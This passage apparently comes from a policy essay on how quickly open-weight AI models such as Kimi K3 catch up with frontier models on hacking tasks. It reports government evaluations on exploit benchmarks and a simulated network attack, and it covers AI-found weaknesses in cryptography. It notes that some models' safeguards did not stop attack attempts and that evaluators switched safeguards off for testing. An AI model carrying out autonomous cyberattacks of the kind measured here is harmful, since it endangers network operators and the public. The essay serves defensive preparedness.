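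UK AISI's study doesn't cover biology, where there is less public evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. A few months is very little time for health agencies, because their defences take longer to arrange than software updates.

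UK AISI's measurements and the results for Kimi K3 don't support the view of some commentators that the second interval has already shrunk to nothing. In late June, the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed and argued that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. The UK AISI measurements came a month later.

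### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the case with the best-documented dates. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, far too large to run on an ordinary computer. At first people could use it only through hosted services, but the company planned to release the weights (the parameters themselves) by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment at 8 a.m. US Eastern time on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

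Moonshot released the weights on schedule. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), a countdown on the site that hosts them, had given the date as 27 July, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirmed that they appeared that day. *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (Beijing Daily, 2026) put the announcement late at night Beijing time, which would have been late morning in New York. Defenders therefore had just over four days' notice, from a Thursday to a Monday. A security team that doesn't work weekends would have had between two and three working days.

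Even that overstates the notice, because people could already use the hosted model from 16 July. Moonshot could in principle monitor those users and ban them, which it can't do to someone running a private copy. But an attacker willing to take that risk had access to the model a week before the public warning.

The institutes ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The flaws, all from after 2023, are in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an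 attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

On the Last Ones range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The range had the usual limitations, and its designers had deliberately made the attack possible to complete.

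Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so those models scored higher than they would for an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's scores are much closer to what its users get. Kimi K3 and the American models differ greatly in skill, but they probably differ less in what an attacker can easily get from them.

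The Decoder suggested that the gap in skill came from how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If the accusation and the explanation are both right, a developer's safeguards also give defenders more time by making its model's hacking skills harder to copy.

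The joint assessment described what the model could do but gave security teams no advice. On 27 August, a month after the weights were released, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies issued a more urgent public appeal, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the companies expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets.

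### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

UK AISI found Mythos Preview to be the first model that could complete The Last Ones. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 111 days before the release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. British business leaders had 103 days, because the ministers' letter that drew on UK AISI's tests went out on 15 April.

The 111-day interval, about 3.6 months, is shorter than the lowest figure in UK AISI's study. But Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts doesn't show that it matches Mythos Preview, which completed the attack three times out of ten in April and six times in a later version.

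With only ten attempts, the completions alone can't rule out that Kimi K3 was as reliable as the April version, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once about 15% of the time. A model with a 60% success rate would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so Kimi K3 was almost certainly less reliable than the later version.

The average number of steps is more informative. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, five more than Kimi K3. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. By this measure, Kimi K3 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and came out in February. That gives a lag of about five months, well within UK AISI's range.

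This is little comfort to a company with a weak network. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Attackers face practical obstacles, since failed attempts may set off alarms and the model's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). But a well-funded group could rent the hardware, and alarms help only if somebody responds to them.

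### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Developers also discover things that defenders need to know, and they can report them directly to a security agency. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

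The government had already told the public about the problem. On 2 December the NSA urged those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. It also told operators to find and remove several older encryption methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office attributed the discoveries to American AI companies and judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

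Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December and published *Cryptographic agility* (2026), a blog post about keeping up with faster changes in cryptography. The companies issued their own statement two days later. By then, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

We can't calculate the first interval here because the companies are withholding the exact discovery dates. Some businesses heard more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, in which he wrote that Cloudflare had been "briefed on something" and couldn't yet give all the details. Banks and utilities may have had similar briefings without mentioning them.

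None of the official statements identified the affected algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worried that the resulting panic would lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and take important systems offline. That concern is reasonable, but organisations can act without the missing details. The companies say the new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, so the remedy is to move to them whichever algorithm is affected. Defenders had less idea how to respond to Kimi K3, although they learned far more about it.

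The second interval is also unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, which is at the latest just under seven months after the NSA's warning. That matches the upper end of UK AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models, perhaps by coincidence. The lag was measured on hacking tasks and may not apply to original mathematics, and the models that found the weaknesses weren't public. It's already too late for some data, since the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

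No public evidence shows that either institute was involved. The companies don't mention them, and CAISI wasn't among the agencies behind the American joint statement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. That makes UK AISI an unlikely source for the NCSC, but it doesn't show whether the institute knew of the discovery.

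CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), announced on 3 December that it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks the announcement refers to work Anthropic published on 30 November, not to the private findings. CAISI could still have helped privately, since it has access to unreleased models and works with the NSA.

The NSA may get even earlier notice in future. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any further work, including one that would give it a "first look" at the findings. Under such a rule, how long everyone else waited would depend largely on how quickly the NSA chose to share a finding.
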